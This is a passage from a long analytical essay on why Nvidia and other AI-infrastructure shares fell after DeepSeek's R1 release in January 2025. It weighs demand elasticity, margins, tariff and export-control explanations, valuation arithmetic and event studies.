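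Thompson's observation means that engineers are a partial substitute for chips. Emanuel put the pay of a top GPU programmer at about $650,000 a year, so a team of 100 would cost $65 million. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on compute would recover that sum if the team cut its compute bill by 6.5%, but one that spends $50 million would lose money however much the team saved. Nvidia's largest customers therefore have the most to gain from optimising, and their gain increases with Nvidia's prices.

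However, PTX is Nvidia's language and works only on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's work let it buy fewer Nvidia chips but did not make it easier to switch to another supplier. By the earlier reasoning about a sole supplier, such a saving hurts Nvidia's margins only if customers can also buy elsewhere or already own enough chips to delay buying more.

Yuxi Liu, who blogs about AI, thought Nvidia's customers would soon have other suppliers. Google might start selling TPUs to outsiders, and Microsoft, Amazon and various start-ups had their own chip designs. Liu expected total chip profits to grow with AI, but Nvidia's share of them to shrink. Liu also thought competition between designers would lower their margins and allow TSMC to charge more. Liu had bought shares in both Nvidia and TSMC after R1 came out.

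Liu also described how Nvidia could lose profit even if no rival copied its chips. If the reinforcement learning behind R1 worked best as a long series of small steps instead of many calculations at once, laboratories would want a different kind of machine for that stage, and its maker would take part of the profit. Liu was speculating, because laboratories had only begun these experiments.

### Whether fewer chips per model means fewer chips

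Emanuel also argued that expected demand for compute might have to come down by a factor of 25 or 30. The Felder Report, an investment newsletter, highlighted his claim that DeepSeek had matched its rivals at about 1/45th of the computing cost, which suggested that the industry was "massively over-provisioning."

A factor that large is hard to defend. Training V3 took one-eleventh of the GPU-hours used for Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, published in the weeks after the fall, estimates that pre-training ordinarily becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, progress over the five months between the two models would account for part of the gap, leaving an unexpected gain of about sevenfold. Dividing all demand by any such number also assumes that inference became cheaper by as much as training, and that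 nobody buys more AI when it gets cheaper.

Emanuel expected optimists to reply that fast growth would soon make up for a one-time saving. If the use of AI doubled every year and customers did not respond to the lower price, growth would take 4.6 years to restore chip demand after a 25-fold saving and 2.8 years after a sevenfold saving. Either delay would hurt a share price that depends on profits at the end of the decade.

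Liu accused the professional commentators of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. One of Liu's examples was Nirgunan Tiruchelvam of Aletheia Capital, who had said DeepSeek called into question the resources companies had devoted to AI. According to TechStory, Justin Post of Bank of America similarly expected cheaper training to save money for advertising and consumer applications and to reduce the revenues of AI infrastructure suppliers. Those revenues would fall only if buyers didn't spend the savings on more AI.

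Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI, gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the fallacy. Suppose a model needs a certain amount of compute to complete a task, and more compute adds nothing. If a new model completes the same tasks with a tenth of the compute, chip use for those tasks falls by 90%. Only new tasks can make up the loss, and people would need to find enough of them to have ten times as many tasks in total.

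Ruthenis offered some evidence for this argument. Reasoning models in January 2025 could use chains of reasoning well only when these were about as long as the ones in their training. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work, needed close supervision by a competent person, so human attention limited their use more than the price of chips did. Ruthenis did not fully endorse the argument and thought the fall might have had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

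The argument is consistent, but it holds only if extra compute does not improve the answers and cheaper answers do not attract many new tasks. Both conditions are plausible for a technology that has stopped improving. Neither would hold for a model that could finish whole jobs without supervision, because human attention would no longer limit the number of tasks. Ruthenis's case for lower chip sales was therefore largely a forecast that AI would stay about as capable as it was.

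### The appeal to Jevons

Late the night before the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that the Jevons paradox had struck again. He predicted that AI use would soar, "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". Pat Gelsinger, who had recently left as Intel's chief executive, compared computing to a gas that expands to fill the available space. *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* (McKenna, 2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that the markets were "getting it wrong".

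Nadella had reason to want investors to believe him, since Microsoft was spending about $80 billion that year on AI data centres. But Microsoft buys chips and sells computing, so it would profit most from heavy use of AI and low chip prices. His post described AI itself as the commodity and did not imply that Nvidia would keep its margin.

Bank analysts explained how sales might rise. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quotes several of their notes from that Monday. Mizuho's analysts expected lower costs to bring in customers who could not yet afford AI. Ed Mills of Raymond James called the efficiency gain "an accelerant for AI workloads", and his firm thought hyperscalers would earn back their investment sooner. These are good reasons to expect more use, but they don't show that the added use would outweigh the chip time saved on each task.

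Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* argues that demand for inference is likely to be very elastic, because the cost of computing fell for 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly. Epoch AI found that US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but then fell to about 0.6% even though computing kept getting cheaper. Once most people had a computer and a phone, lower prices did less to increase sales.

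Epoch AI accepted that no economic law guarantees the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption, as happened with coal. Demand for AI could become saturated, and then halving the compute needed to run a model would mainly reduce the amount of computing. Epoch AI still expected spending to rise because AI might replace human labour, and US wages come to about 60% of GDP. If spending on compute reached that level, it would be a hundred times higher. This argument is much stronger than the analogy with coal, but it depends on AI being able to do most people's jobs.

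Epoch AI also pointed out that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. As with Scottish ironmaking, this doesn't show how much of the growth came from efficiency.

### What the buyers and banks reported

Morgan Stanley's analysts had more direct evidence. They asked several industry sources and said, in a line quoted by Zvi, that DeepSeek was "not affecting plans for GPU buildouts". Blockworks reported that Meta and Microsoft confirmed their spending plans the same week. Customers know their own orders, so this was good evidence that Nvidia's sales would hold up in 2025. It was weaker evidence about later years, whose expected profits account for most of the share price. Companies had set these budgets before R1 appeared, and few would revise them so quickly.

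Liu reproduced what may be a longer copy of the Morgan Stanley note, but warned that it could not be verified. This copy is less optimistic than the line that circulated. In it, the analysts thought growth in capital spending could slow as each dollar achieved more. They also thought R1 put pressure on the largest spenders to justify bigger training runs, since others could use the results at much lower cost.

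Other analysts defended Nvidia by disputing the reported saving. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush considered DeepSeek's $6 million figure misleading at best and told clients that the fall was a "golden buying opportunity". Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird said that DeepSeek had built on existing research, so its costs were "not remotely comparable" with those of a model built from scratch. These objections are hard to reconcile with the Jevons argument, because if the saving was not real, there was no cheaper AI to attract new customers.

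Both defences led to the advice most analysts were already giving, which was to buy Nvidia. MarketWatch found that on the morning of 31 January, 61 of 67 analysts rated Nvidia a buy and none rated it a sell. Banks have commercial reasons to avoid sell ratings, because they want business from the companies they cover and their clients often own the shares. Angelo Zino of CFRA Research was more measured, telling McKenna that the direction of the market's moves made sense but perhaps not their size.

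### Better algorithms and more chips

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed that clever methods replace computing power. In a post that Zvi reproduced, he called the two "complementary, not in competition", because a laboratory can adopt a better algorithm and get even more from it with a larger cluster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its research chief, Mark Chen, also said the company would keep adding compute. OpenAI was raising money for the Stargate data centres at the time.

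Brown was right about the engineering, but a better algorithm increases a chip maker's sales only if it makes the next chip worth more to the laboratory. If every tenfold increase in useful work adds the same value, as in the earlier model, the next chip is worth no more than before, and Nvidia keeps its sales without increasing them.

Some methods give laboratories a reason to buy more chips because they work best at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a factor of 10 to 50 in compute for large models. Another technique, multi-query attention, saved no compute in training. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to keep improving models at sizes nobody had yet tried. By contrast, it said that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, mostly helps more companies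 reach a level that others have already reached.

Rivalry between laboratories also supports demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold advantage in compute remains tenfold if every laboratory benefits equally from a new method. A laboratory that buys chips to stay ahead therefore has as much reason to buy them after a breakthrough as before, provided its investors will still pay for them.

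### Nvidia's own reply

Nvidia responded on the day of the fall with an emailed statement, which appears in TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*. The company praised DeepSeek and said that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs and high-performance networking". It described R1 as an example of test-time scaling, which means using more compute on each question to get better answers. The claim about inference had some support, since DeepSeek was struggling that Monday to serve all its new users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*.

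The shares had fallen because investors thought inference might need fewer chips than they had expected. Saying that it needs "significant numbers" of them does not address that concern, because no one disputed that it needs many.

In a February interview that Fortune (2025) reported, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and one of its largest shareholders, said that investors had imagined a world of "pretraining and then inference" and had overlooked the work of teaching models to reason, which also takes a great deal of computing. R1 was not a good example of this, since turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% of the GPU-hours that V3 had needed, but Huang's claim was about how much laboratories would spend on this stage in future.

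### More chips at lower prices

Nvidia's shareholders could lose if chip prices fell, even if the optimists were right about volume. The table shows how many more chips Nvidia would have to sell at lower margins to earn the same gross profit. It starts from a chip that costs 25 to make and sells for 100, which gives the 75% margin that analysts expected.

| Gross margin | Chip price | Gross profit per chip | Sales needed for the same total |
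|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 75 | × 1 |
| 70% | 83 | 58 | × 1.3 |
| 60% | 62.5 | 37.5 | × 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | × 3 |
| 20% | 31 | 6 | × 12 |

At a 60% margin, which Emanuel gave as the best that DRAM makers achieve, sales would have to double, and at their average of about 20%, sales would have to rise twelvefold. Computer memory use has grown enormously over the decades, but its makers don't earn margins like Nvidia's, so strong demand alone doesn't protect a supplier.

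The argument about margins also has a gap, because an efficient model doesn't create a substitute for Nvidia's chips. Someone still has to make one that customers can use. R1 shows how close the alternatives were. Its parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than any single accelerator could hold. A post that Zvi reproduced listed the memory and price of three chips, which is enough to calculate how many of each would be needed to hold R1.

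| Chip | Memory | Price | Chips to hold R1 | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | $25,000 | 9 | $225,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | $20,000 | 4 | $80,000 |
| Apple M2 Ultra | 192 GB | $5,000 | 4 | $20,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because each customer conversation takes extra memory. Apple's chip also reads its memory at about a quarter of the H100's speed, so it suits a single user better than a data centre. AMD's chip reads its memory faster than the H100 and was still much cheaper, so price and memory don't explain any preference data centres had for Nvidia. Emanuel attributed that preference to AMD's software and its slower connections between chips.

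Thompson thought that customers might avoid the problem of connecting chips by running a model for inference on a single AMD chip. That would work for smaller models but not for R1. NVIDIA emphasized this on its blog, explaining that R1 sends each piece of text to eight of 256 experts in every layer, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. Its example was a server with eight linked H200s.

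Still, Nvidia could not rely on inference to protect its margins. Kahn noted that Nvidia had less of an edge in inference than in training, and that AMD and the start-up Groq claimed to run trained models faster and with less power. If spending shifted from training to inference, customers could therefore buy more chips but find it easier to buy them from Nvidia's competitors.

### Who sold, and why

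Emanuel's post spread so quickly that some people thought it had helped cause the fall. It went from 35 people reading at once on Saturday morning to 1,500 that night, and at one point the traffic crashed the site. The investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers. A Dropbox executive's thread that mentioned it drew more than 13 million views. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever", and The Felder Report told readers who wanted to understand the fall to "look no further".

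Nvidia's shares rose in the week of R1's release, which ended on 24 January, even though V3's training cost had been public for a month. Something changed over the weekend, when Emanuel's post appeared. Meanwhile, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, according to Understanding AI, and it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app. An investor who sold on Monday could have been reacting to the post, the app or the news coverage.

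Emanuel's website statistics showed more readers in San Jose, close to Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city. He told MarketWatch that many were probably Nvidia employees, and that some of them sold shares they had held for years. MarketWatch thought this plausible but hard to prove. Website statistics don't identify employers, and San Jose has many other technology companies. Nvidia's financial year had also ended that Sunday, and companies commonly bar employees with access to financial results from trading until the results are public.

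The hedge funds' phone calls are no better as evidence. They show that professional investors took Emanuel seriously after the fall, when they may have been looking for an explanation of losses they had already suffered. In *Bankless' DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock (2025)*, a podcast recorded that week, Emanuel said that the 45-fold cost advantage was only part of the story.

Investors may also have sold for reasons other than elasticity or margins. A technology commentator who posts as Roon suggested that the US might tighten restrictions on chip exports, or that a free model as good as R1 would leave several American laboratories without funding. Understanding AI suspected that traders had heard about planned tariffs on Taiwanese chips, but said it could not prove this. Liu thought that many traders simply didn't understand the technology.

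What people wrote also doesn't reliably show how they traded. Emanuel argued against Nvidia but did not bet against it, and Liu owned the shares despite expecting lower margins. Zvi knew people with a good understanding of AI who bought more Nvidia that Monday. Only brokers' records could show who bought and who sold that day.

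## How share prices moved in January 2025

Investors' motives that Monday are hard to establish, but price records show when the fall happened and which companies it hit. That is enough to test most of the explanations commentators offered.

### From December to 28 January

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in late December 2024, and no sell-off followed. More than two weeks before share prices fell, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, called DeepSeek's success AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025). R1 came out on 20 January, a public holiday when US exchanges were closed. Nvidia's shares rose over the four remaining trading days that week. Nvidia also overtook Apple that week as the most valuable listed company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

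By the morning of Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Aspan's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025). Selling had begun before New York opened. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported that SoftBank and Advantest, a maker of chip-testing equipment, each lost more than 8% in Tokyo. Nvidia was down 13% by late morning, more than 15% around midday and 17.0% at the close. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) gives the closing price as $118.42, down $24.20 from Friday.

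Nvidia's loss of $589 billion was more than twice the previous one-day record, the $279 billion it lost in September 2024. The percentage drop was less unusual, since the shares had fallen by a similar percentage on one day in March 2020, early in the pandemic. The dollar loss was so large partly because the shares had risen about ninefold over 2023 and 2024.

On Tuesday Nvidia's shares fell briefly after the open and then climbed for most of the day, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia rises more than 8%, bouncing back from Monday's AI stock rout*. They closed at $128.86, up $10.44 or 8.8%, which recovered 43% of Monday's loss (10.44 ÷ 24.20) but left them 9.6% below Friday's close. The rest of the chip industry hardly recovered. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which includes Nvidia, gained only 1.1%, according to the next day's *Stock Market Update* (2025), so its other members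 together must have gained less.

### Which companies lost value

The table groups companies by what they sell. Most of the figures for large technology companies come from Taboga, those for AMD and TSMC from Understanding AI, and those for electricity and data-centre equipment from Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%*.

| What the companies sell | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
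| Cooling and networking for data centres | Vertiv −29.9%, Arista −22.4% |
| Electricity and turbines | Vistra −28.3%, GE Vernova −21.6%, Constellation −21.0% |
| Chip designs | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17%, AMD −6% |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC −12% |
| Cloud computing and AI services | Oracle −14%, Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2% |
| Social media and consumer devices | Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.2% |
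| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% |

Server makers also fell. Dell and Super Micro, which build machines around Nvidia's chips, each lost at least 8.7%. Fortune described the semiconductor index's one-day fall as its largest since 2020.

It was an ordinary day for shares outside AI. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally rose 0.1%, and six of the index's eleven sectors gained. Investors thought the news mattered mainly to companies that supply AI data centres.

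### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations circulated that week, and each implies a different set of losers.

| Explanation | Nvidia | Rival chip designers | Electricity and cooling | Large chip buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs less computing | Down | Down | Down | Up, if they save money |
| Rivals erode Nvidia's pricing power | Down | Up | Unchanged or up | Up |
| Tighter US export controls | Down | Down | Little change | Little change |
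| Tariffs on Taiwanese chips | Down | Down | Down slightly | Down |
| What happened | −17.0% | −6% to −17% | −21% to −30% | −4.2% to +1.9% |

Lower expected demand for computing fits the share price moves best. Vistra sells electricity, so its sales depend on how many chips its customers run rather than on Nvidia's profit per chip. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* quotes an analyst who applied this reasoning to Siemens Energy, a German gas turbine maker whose shares fell 20%. He said expectations of electricity consumption will decline if AI models become cheaper to run.

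Shares in suppliers of cooling and power fell further than Nvidia's. Much of Vertiv's expected growth depended on data centres that customers had yet to build, and a modest cut in the planned total can remove most of the new orders, as the earlier example of a company with 100 accelerators showed. These shares also had further to fall because investors had bid them up on hopes for AI. In 2024, Vistra's gained 257% and Vertiv's 136%.

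A loss of pricing power at Nvidia doesn't explain the share price moves well. If investors had expected customers to leave Nvidia for rivals, they should have bought the rivals, but Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, fell as much as Nvidia did. Cheaper accelerators would also have let customers build more data centres, which would have helped Vertiv. AMD's smaller loss could mean that some investors expected it to gain customers, but AMD also depended less on AI chips than Nvidia did. Jeffrey Emanuel's essay may have started many investors thinking about Nvidia's margins, but judging by the pattern of losses, investors seem to have expected customers to buy less hardware.

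Investors may also have expected chip prices to fall. If Nvidia's margins came from a shortage, weaker demand would end the shortage sooner and lower prices for every seller at once. The share prices are therefore not enough to distinguish an expected fall in the number of chips sold from an expected fall in scarcity rent, the extra profit sellers earn during a shortage.

The export-control explanation is that investors expected tighter limits on chip sales because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Roon expected harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, and Albergotti thought the government might restrict lower-end processors as well. But the policy could have moved either way. According to Understanding AI, supporters said the controls needed a few more years to work, while critics took R1 as a sign that they had failed. Tighter controls would also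 have hurt Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia's chips, yet Alibaba rose 2.9% and Tencent 1.4%. Nor would tighter controls explain why US electricity companies lost a fifth of their value.

Share prices give more support to Roon's other idea, that a free model would cut off funding for American laboratories. SoftBank and Oracle had joined OpenAI's Stargate project six days earlier, and SoftBank's shares fell more than 8% and Oracle's 14%. Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic but had its own large cloud business, gained slightly. SoftBank is an imperfect test because it also controls the chip designer Arm, whose shares plunged that day. The funding explanation is also a version of the first explanation, since laboratories without money buy less computing.

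### The tariff explanation

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thought it made no sense to blame DeepSeek for the fall in Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and he could not see why investors would take a week to react to its R1 model. He suggested that someone had tipped off traders about a plan to tax chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors.

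The plan became public that evening, after US markets had closed. In a speech that began at 5:33 p.m., *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, Trump (2025) promised tariffs on foreign chips "in a very near future" and said manufacturers would not want to pay "a 25-, 50-, or even 100-percent tax". Nvidia's shares did not fall again on Tuesday, and Lee took this as a sign that the price already included the news.

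A tariff could have been large enough to justify Monday's fall, but only if traders believed that it was nearly certain, would last for many years and would come entirely out of Nvidia's profit. In the earlier example, a chip costs 25 to make and sells for 100. If Nvidia paid a 50% tariff on the manufacturing cost and could not pass it on, its gross profit per chip would drop from 75 to 62.5, or by 17%. A tariff of about 13% on the full selling price would have the same effect.

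Zvi doubted that investors believed this. Trump had made the threat before, so investors already knew part of it, and Zvi thought it was probably a bluff to make TSMC build more factories in America. De Vynck and Timsit (2025) also described the announcement as a repeated campaign promise. The lack of a second fall doesn't settle which view is right because, as Roon pointed out, it could mean either that investors had priced the tariff in on Monday or that they didn't find the threat credible.

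Tuesday's 8.8% rise is harder for Lee to explain. If leaked news had caused Monday's fall and the speech had merely confirmed it, the shares should have stayed roughly where they were. To rise that much, they would have needed either a milder announcement than traders had expected or unrelated good news. Someone who bought Nvidia late on Monday morning, when the shares were down 13%, was about 4% ahead by Tuesday's close, although Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, complained that insiders had cheated people who bought on Monday.

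The other companies' share prices are stronger evidence against the tariff theory. A tariff on Taiwanese chips could also hurt Apple, whose phone processors are made by TSMC, but Apple rose 3.2%. It could help Advantest and the Dutch company ASML, which sell equipment that new American chip factories would need, but both fell. A tariff might slow the building of data centres in the United States, but hardly by enough to explain Vistra's 28% fall. A few traders may have acted on tariff rumours, but DeepSeek explains much more of the price movements.

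### How small a change in expectations was enough

A 17% fall in a company worth about $3.5 trillion looks like a drastic change of mind. It need not have been one. If profit grows at a constant yearly rate g forever, the sum of discounted profits from the start of this account simplifies to:

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

With a required return (r) of 10% and growth (g) of 5%, a share is worth 20 times next year's profit. A 17% fall in value lowers that multiple to 16.6, which means that r − g rises from 5% to about 6%. Investors only have to lower their growth forecast by about one percentage point to produce this fall. The table shows other changes that have the same effect.

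| What investors come to expect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth every year | 5% | 4% |
| Higher required return | 10% | 11% |
| Lower profit every year, with growth unchanged | 100 | 83 |
| No profit for four years, then a return to the old path | 100 | 0 for four years |

The value is even more sensitive when the multiple is high. Nvidia traded at 31 times expected profit that February, which makes r − g only 3.2%, so an increase of about 0.7 of a percentage point is enough to cut the value by about 17%. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) noted that small changes in growth and discount rates could remove a trillion dollars from Nvidia's value. In the example with a multiple of 20, a loss of that size takes a change of about two percentage points.

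The formula is too simple for a company whose profits had been growing at far more than 5% a year. Losing one point of growth also matters if the loss lasts, since profit would be 9% lower than expected after ten years and 17% lower after twenty. But nobody in January 2025 could forecast Nvidia's growth over twenty years to within one point, so a fall or rise of this size is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

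The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by a tenth of a percentage point that day as investors looked for safer assets. If the return they required from Nvidia had fallen by the same amount, that change alone would have raised its share price by 2%. Lower expected profits or a greater allowance for risk must then have lowered the price by nearly 19%.

### Why investors reacted late

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, a share price already reflects all public information, so it should move only when new information comes out. By that standard, the timing of the fall was strange, because V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week.

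Taboga reports a common explanation, that investors reacted after seeing adoption figures and independent analyses. This is reasonable but incomplete. In December, DeepSeek's cost was a claim by a company few investors knew, so they had good reason to wait for others to test its models. Many people had done so by 27 January. The app's ranking in Apple's store was also new, but it showed that people wanted the app, which is not an obvious reason to expect less use of computing.

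Albergotti blamed a lack of understanding. He said exaggerated claims spread on X and Reddit all weekend and reached the stock market on Monday, and noted that AI researchers had long taken large efficiency gains for granted. Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur whom Zvi quotes, said there were almost no real AI experts in the market.

The experts who read V3's report in December did not sell before everyone else. Many of them thought that cheaper training was good for Nvidia. To profit from the fall, they would have had to predict that other investors would disagree with them, and in which week. Their knowledge of the technology did not help them predict this, so the information could be public for a month without moving the price.

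### Did the shares move in the wrong direction?

Zvi argued that Nvidia's shares should have risen, a stronger claim than that the fall was an overreaction. He imagined the opposite news, that AI progress was "hitting a wall", which would presumably make the shares fall too. Today's price is an average of the prices that investors expect after each possible piece of news, weighted by probability, so good and bad news about the same matter cannot both lower it.

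The test works only if R1 was mainly news about how capable AI could become. Investors seem to have treated it as news about how much computing a given capability needs. The opposite news would be that models need more chips than expected, which could well have raised Nvidia's shares. Someone who thinks demand for AI is inelastic can consistently expect Nvidia to lose both from cheaper models and from a halt in progress. Whether chip shares rose or fell may have depended on how investors interpreted R1. Daniel Eth, another commentator Zvi quotes, thought they would have risen if newspapers had presented R1 as proof that AI was still improving.

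Zvi also quotes the economist Olivier Blanchard, who called DeepSeek perhaps the largest one-day gain in the value of expected productivity in history. Zvi remarked that investors had responded by selling shares in the companies that supply the inputs. Users can gain from a better technology while its suppliers lose, but then the users' shares should have risen. Apple gained roughly $100 billion, but the average large American company gained almost nothing. Investors seem to have priced in Nvidia's loss but not the productivity gain Blanchard described.

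### The short run and the long run

Ben Thompson of Stratechery expected cheaper AI to increase the use of computing. When asked why chip shares were falling, he said that he was describing the long run and "today is the short run". Zvi objected that share prices should already reflect the long run. If investors could foresee a recovery, they would buy immediately and the price would not fall.

The valuation arithmetic supports Zvi. A temporary slump could explain the fall only if it meant four years without profit, and no one predicted that. Thompson's answer makes sense as a description of people absorbing a surprise, but on that reading Monday's price was wrong.

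A better defence of the sellers is that R1 made a bad outcome more likely, though not certain. Suppose Nvidia is worth 100 if it keeps its sales and margins and 40 if it loses them. If investors put the chance of the bad outcome at 10%, the shares are worth 94. A 17% fall takes them to 78, which implies a chance of about 37%. At Tuesday's close, the implied chance is 25%. Investors could make these revisions and still think Nvidia would probably keep its sales and margins.

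In this example, the chance rises from 10% to 37% only if the news is about five times as likely in a world where Nvidia loses its profits as in one where it keeps them. A rise to Tuesday's 25% requires a ratio of three. News of a cheap, open model nearly as good as the best could plausibly justify a ratio of three for someone who had not heard of DeepSeek before. A ratio of five is harder to defend, especially because most of the news was already a week or a month old.

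Brian Colello, who covers Nvidia for the research company Morningstar, kept his estimate of the shares' fair value at $130 because he doubted that Nvidia's largest customers would pause their plans (Colello 2025, *Nvidia*). By that estimate, the shares were about 10% too expensive on Friday, 9% too cheap on Monday and within 1% of the right price on Tuesday. An investor who agreed with him could think that some fall was overdue and that Monday's fall went too far.

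Axios reached a similar view by the end of the week, describing the sell-off as a measured reassessment of where AI profits would go. Nvidia was still worth more than $3 trillion on Thursday. Meta had gained 6.1% since the previous Friday, though it had also published its results in that time.

A year later Nvidia's shares had risen 58% from their price after the fall, according to Reinicke, in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode a "massive overreaction". The sellers look worse in hindsight, but one good year doesn't show whether they or the buyers had judged the odds correctly. An investor who put the chance of disaster at 25%, or even 37%, still thought it would probably not happen, so both the buyers and the more careful sellers would have predicted a good year for Nvidia.

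## What formal event studies found

Suppliers of AI computing lost value on 27 January while most other shares barely moved. An event study estimates how far each share departed from its normal behaviour. Several researchers have applied this method to DeepSeek's release, and their results can be used to test whether value moved from companies that supply computing to those that use it.

### How an event study works

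The researcher first chooses the date on which investors learned the news. The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using several months of prices from before that date. The simplest description of this relation is the market model:

R = α + β × M + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return of a market index. β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, α is its average return on days when the market is flat, and ε is whatever remains. For each day around the event, the researcher subtracts the return that the model predicts from the actual one:

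abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these differences over several days, called the event window. A longer window captures more of the response from investors who react slowly, but also more of the effect of unrelated news.

On 27 January Nvidia returned −17.0% and the S&P 500 −1.5%. Assume that Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2, so that it usually moves twice as much as the index. Its abnormal return is then:

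−17.0% − (0 + 2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%

If Nvidia's abnormal returns on ordinary days had a standard deviation of 2.5% (also an assumption), this return would be 5.6 standard deviations below zero. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance. The test doesn't identify the cause, however, and the result would be the same if a leaked tariff plan had caused the drop.

The index is also a flawed benchmark because it includes Nvidia. Raconteur's *Inside the Deepseek stock market selloff* put seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, at 31% of the S&P 500's value. If Nvidia alone made up 7%, its fall accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the index's 1.5% loss. The table shows how the choice of benchmark changes the result.

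| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Assumed β | Predicted return | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | 2 | −3.0% | −14.0% |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia | −0.33% | 2 | −0.7% | −16.3% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | 1.2 | −10.9% | −6.1% |

The semiconductor index gives the smallest number because it removes the effect of the news on chip makers in general. It would suit a study of whether Nvidia lost ground to its rivals, but not one of whether investors expected the whole industry to sell fewer chips.

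### Losses among US suppliers

*Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares. It also found a stronger effect on specialised AI service companies than on larger ones, as one would expect if large companies have other profits to support their share prices.

Zhao (2025), in the preliminary draft *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured the loss for a wider group: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Tesla and companies in the computer and electronic equipment industries. Their average abnormal return over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January was −4.6%. The result is significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance would produce one this large less than 1% of the time if the test's assumptions held. Companies that had already talked to investors about generative AI did worse than the rest of the group.

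That last comparison is more useful because it links the losses to AI. The −4.6% figure gives a small maker of electronic parts the same weight as Nvidia, and it counts Apple as a supplier even though Apple's shares rose. A group limited to companies that sell to AI data centres would give a cleaner estimate.

Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, followed 11 of the largest US technology companies from ten trading days before R1's release on 20 January to ten days after. They found significant negative abnormal returns before, during and after the release, and unusually heavy trading. R1 could hardly have caused the losses before its release, so the later losses may also have had other causes.

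One possible reason is that the model's predicted returns were too high. Suppose a share beat the market by an average of 0.2% a day during the months used for estimation. The model then predicts that it will beat the market by 4.2% over a 21-day window, so if the share only keeps pace with the market, it appears to have lost 4.2%. Large technology shares had done very well in 2024, so this could easily have happened here. The study adds little to what the raw prices already show.

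Adelabu and Popoola (2026), in *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns*, studied the size of daily price movements as well as their direction. They used GARCH models, which start from the observation that turbulent days tend to follow one another:

variance tomorrow = ω + a × (today's surprise)² + b × variance today

Here ω, a and b are constants estimated from past returns. The closer a + b is to one, the longer the effect of a shock lasts. At 0.95, half of the extra variance remains after about 13 trading days. Adelabu and Popoola studied daily returns for Nvidia, AMD and Intel from January 2015 to March 2025. They found that bad AI news raised volatility more than good news did, and that volatility spread between Nvidia and AMD.

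Such a link could reflect investors seeing a threat to AI chips in general or a shift of customers from Nvidia to AMD, since two shares can both become more volatile while one rises and the other falls. The data cover only about ten weeks after R1's release, which is very little for judging DeepSeek's lasting effect on risk.

### Gains among companies that use AI

The average large American company gained almost nothing on 27 January, but companies that could use cheaper AI may have fared differently from those that couldn't. Zhao tested for this difference in a sample of 3,474 US companies that excluded AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao classed companies as highly exposed if their managers had mentioned generative AI at least once in quarterly calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. This group had 733 companies, or 21% of the sample.

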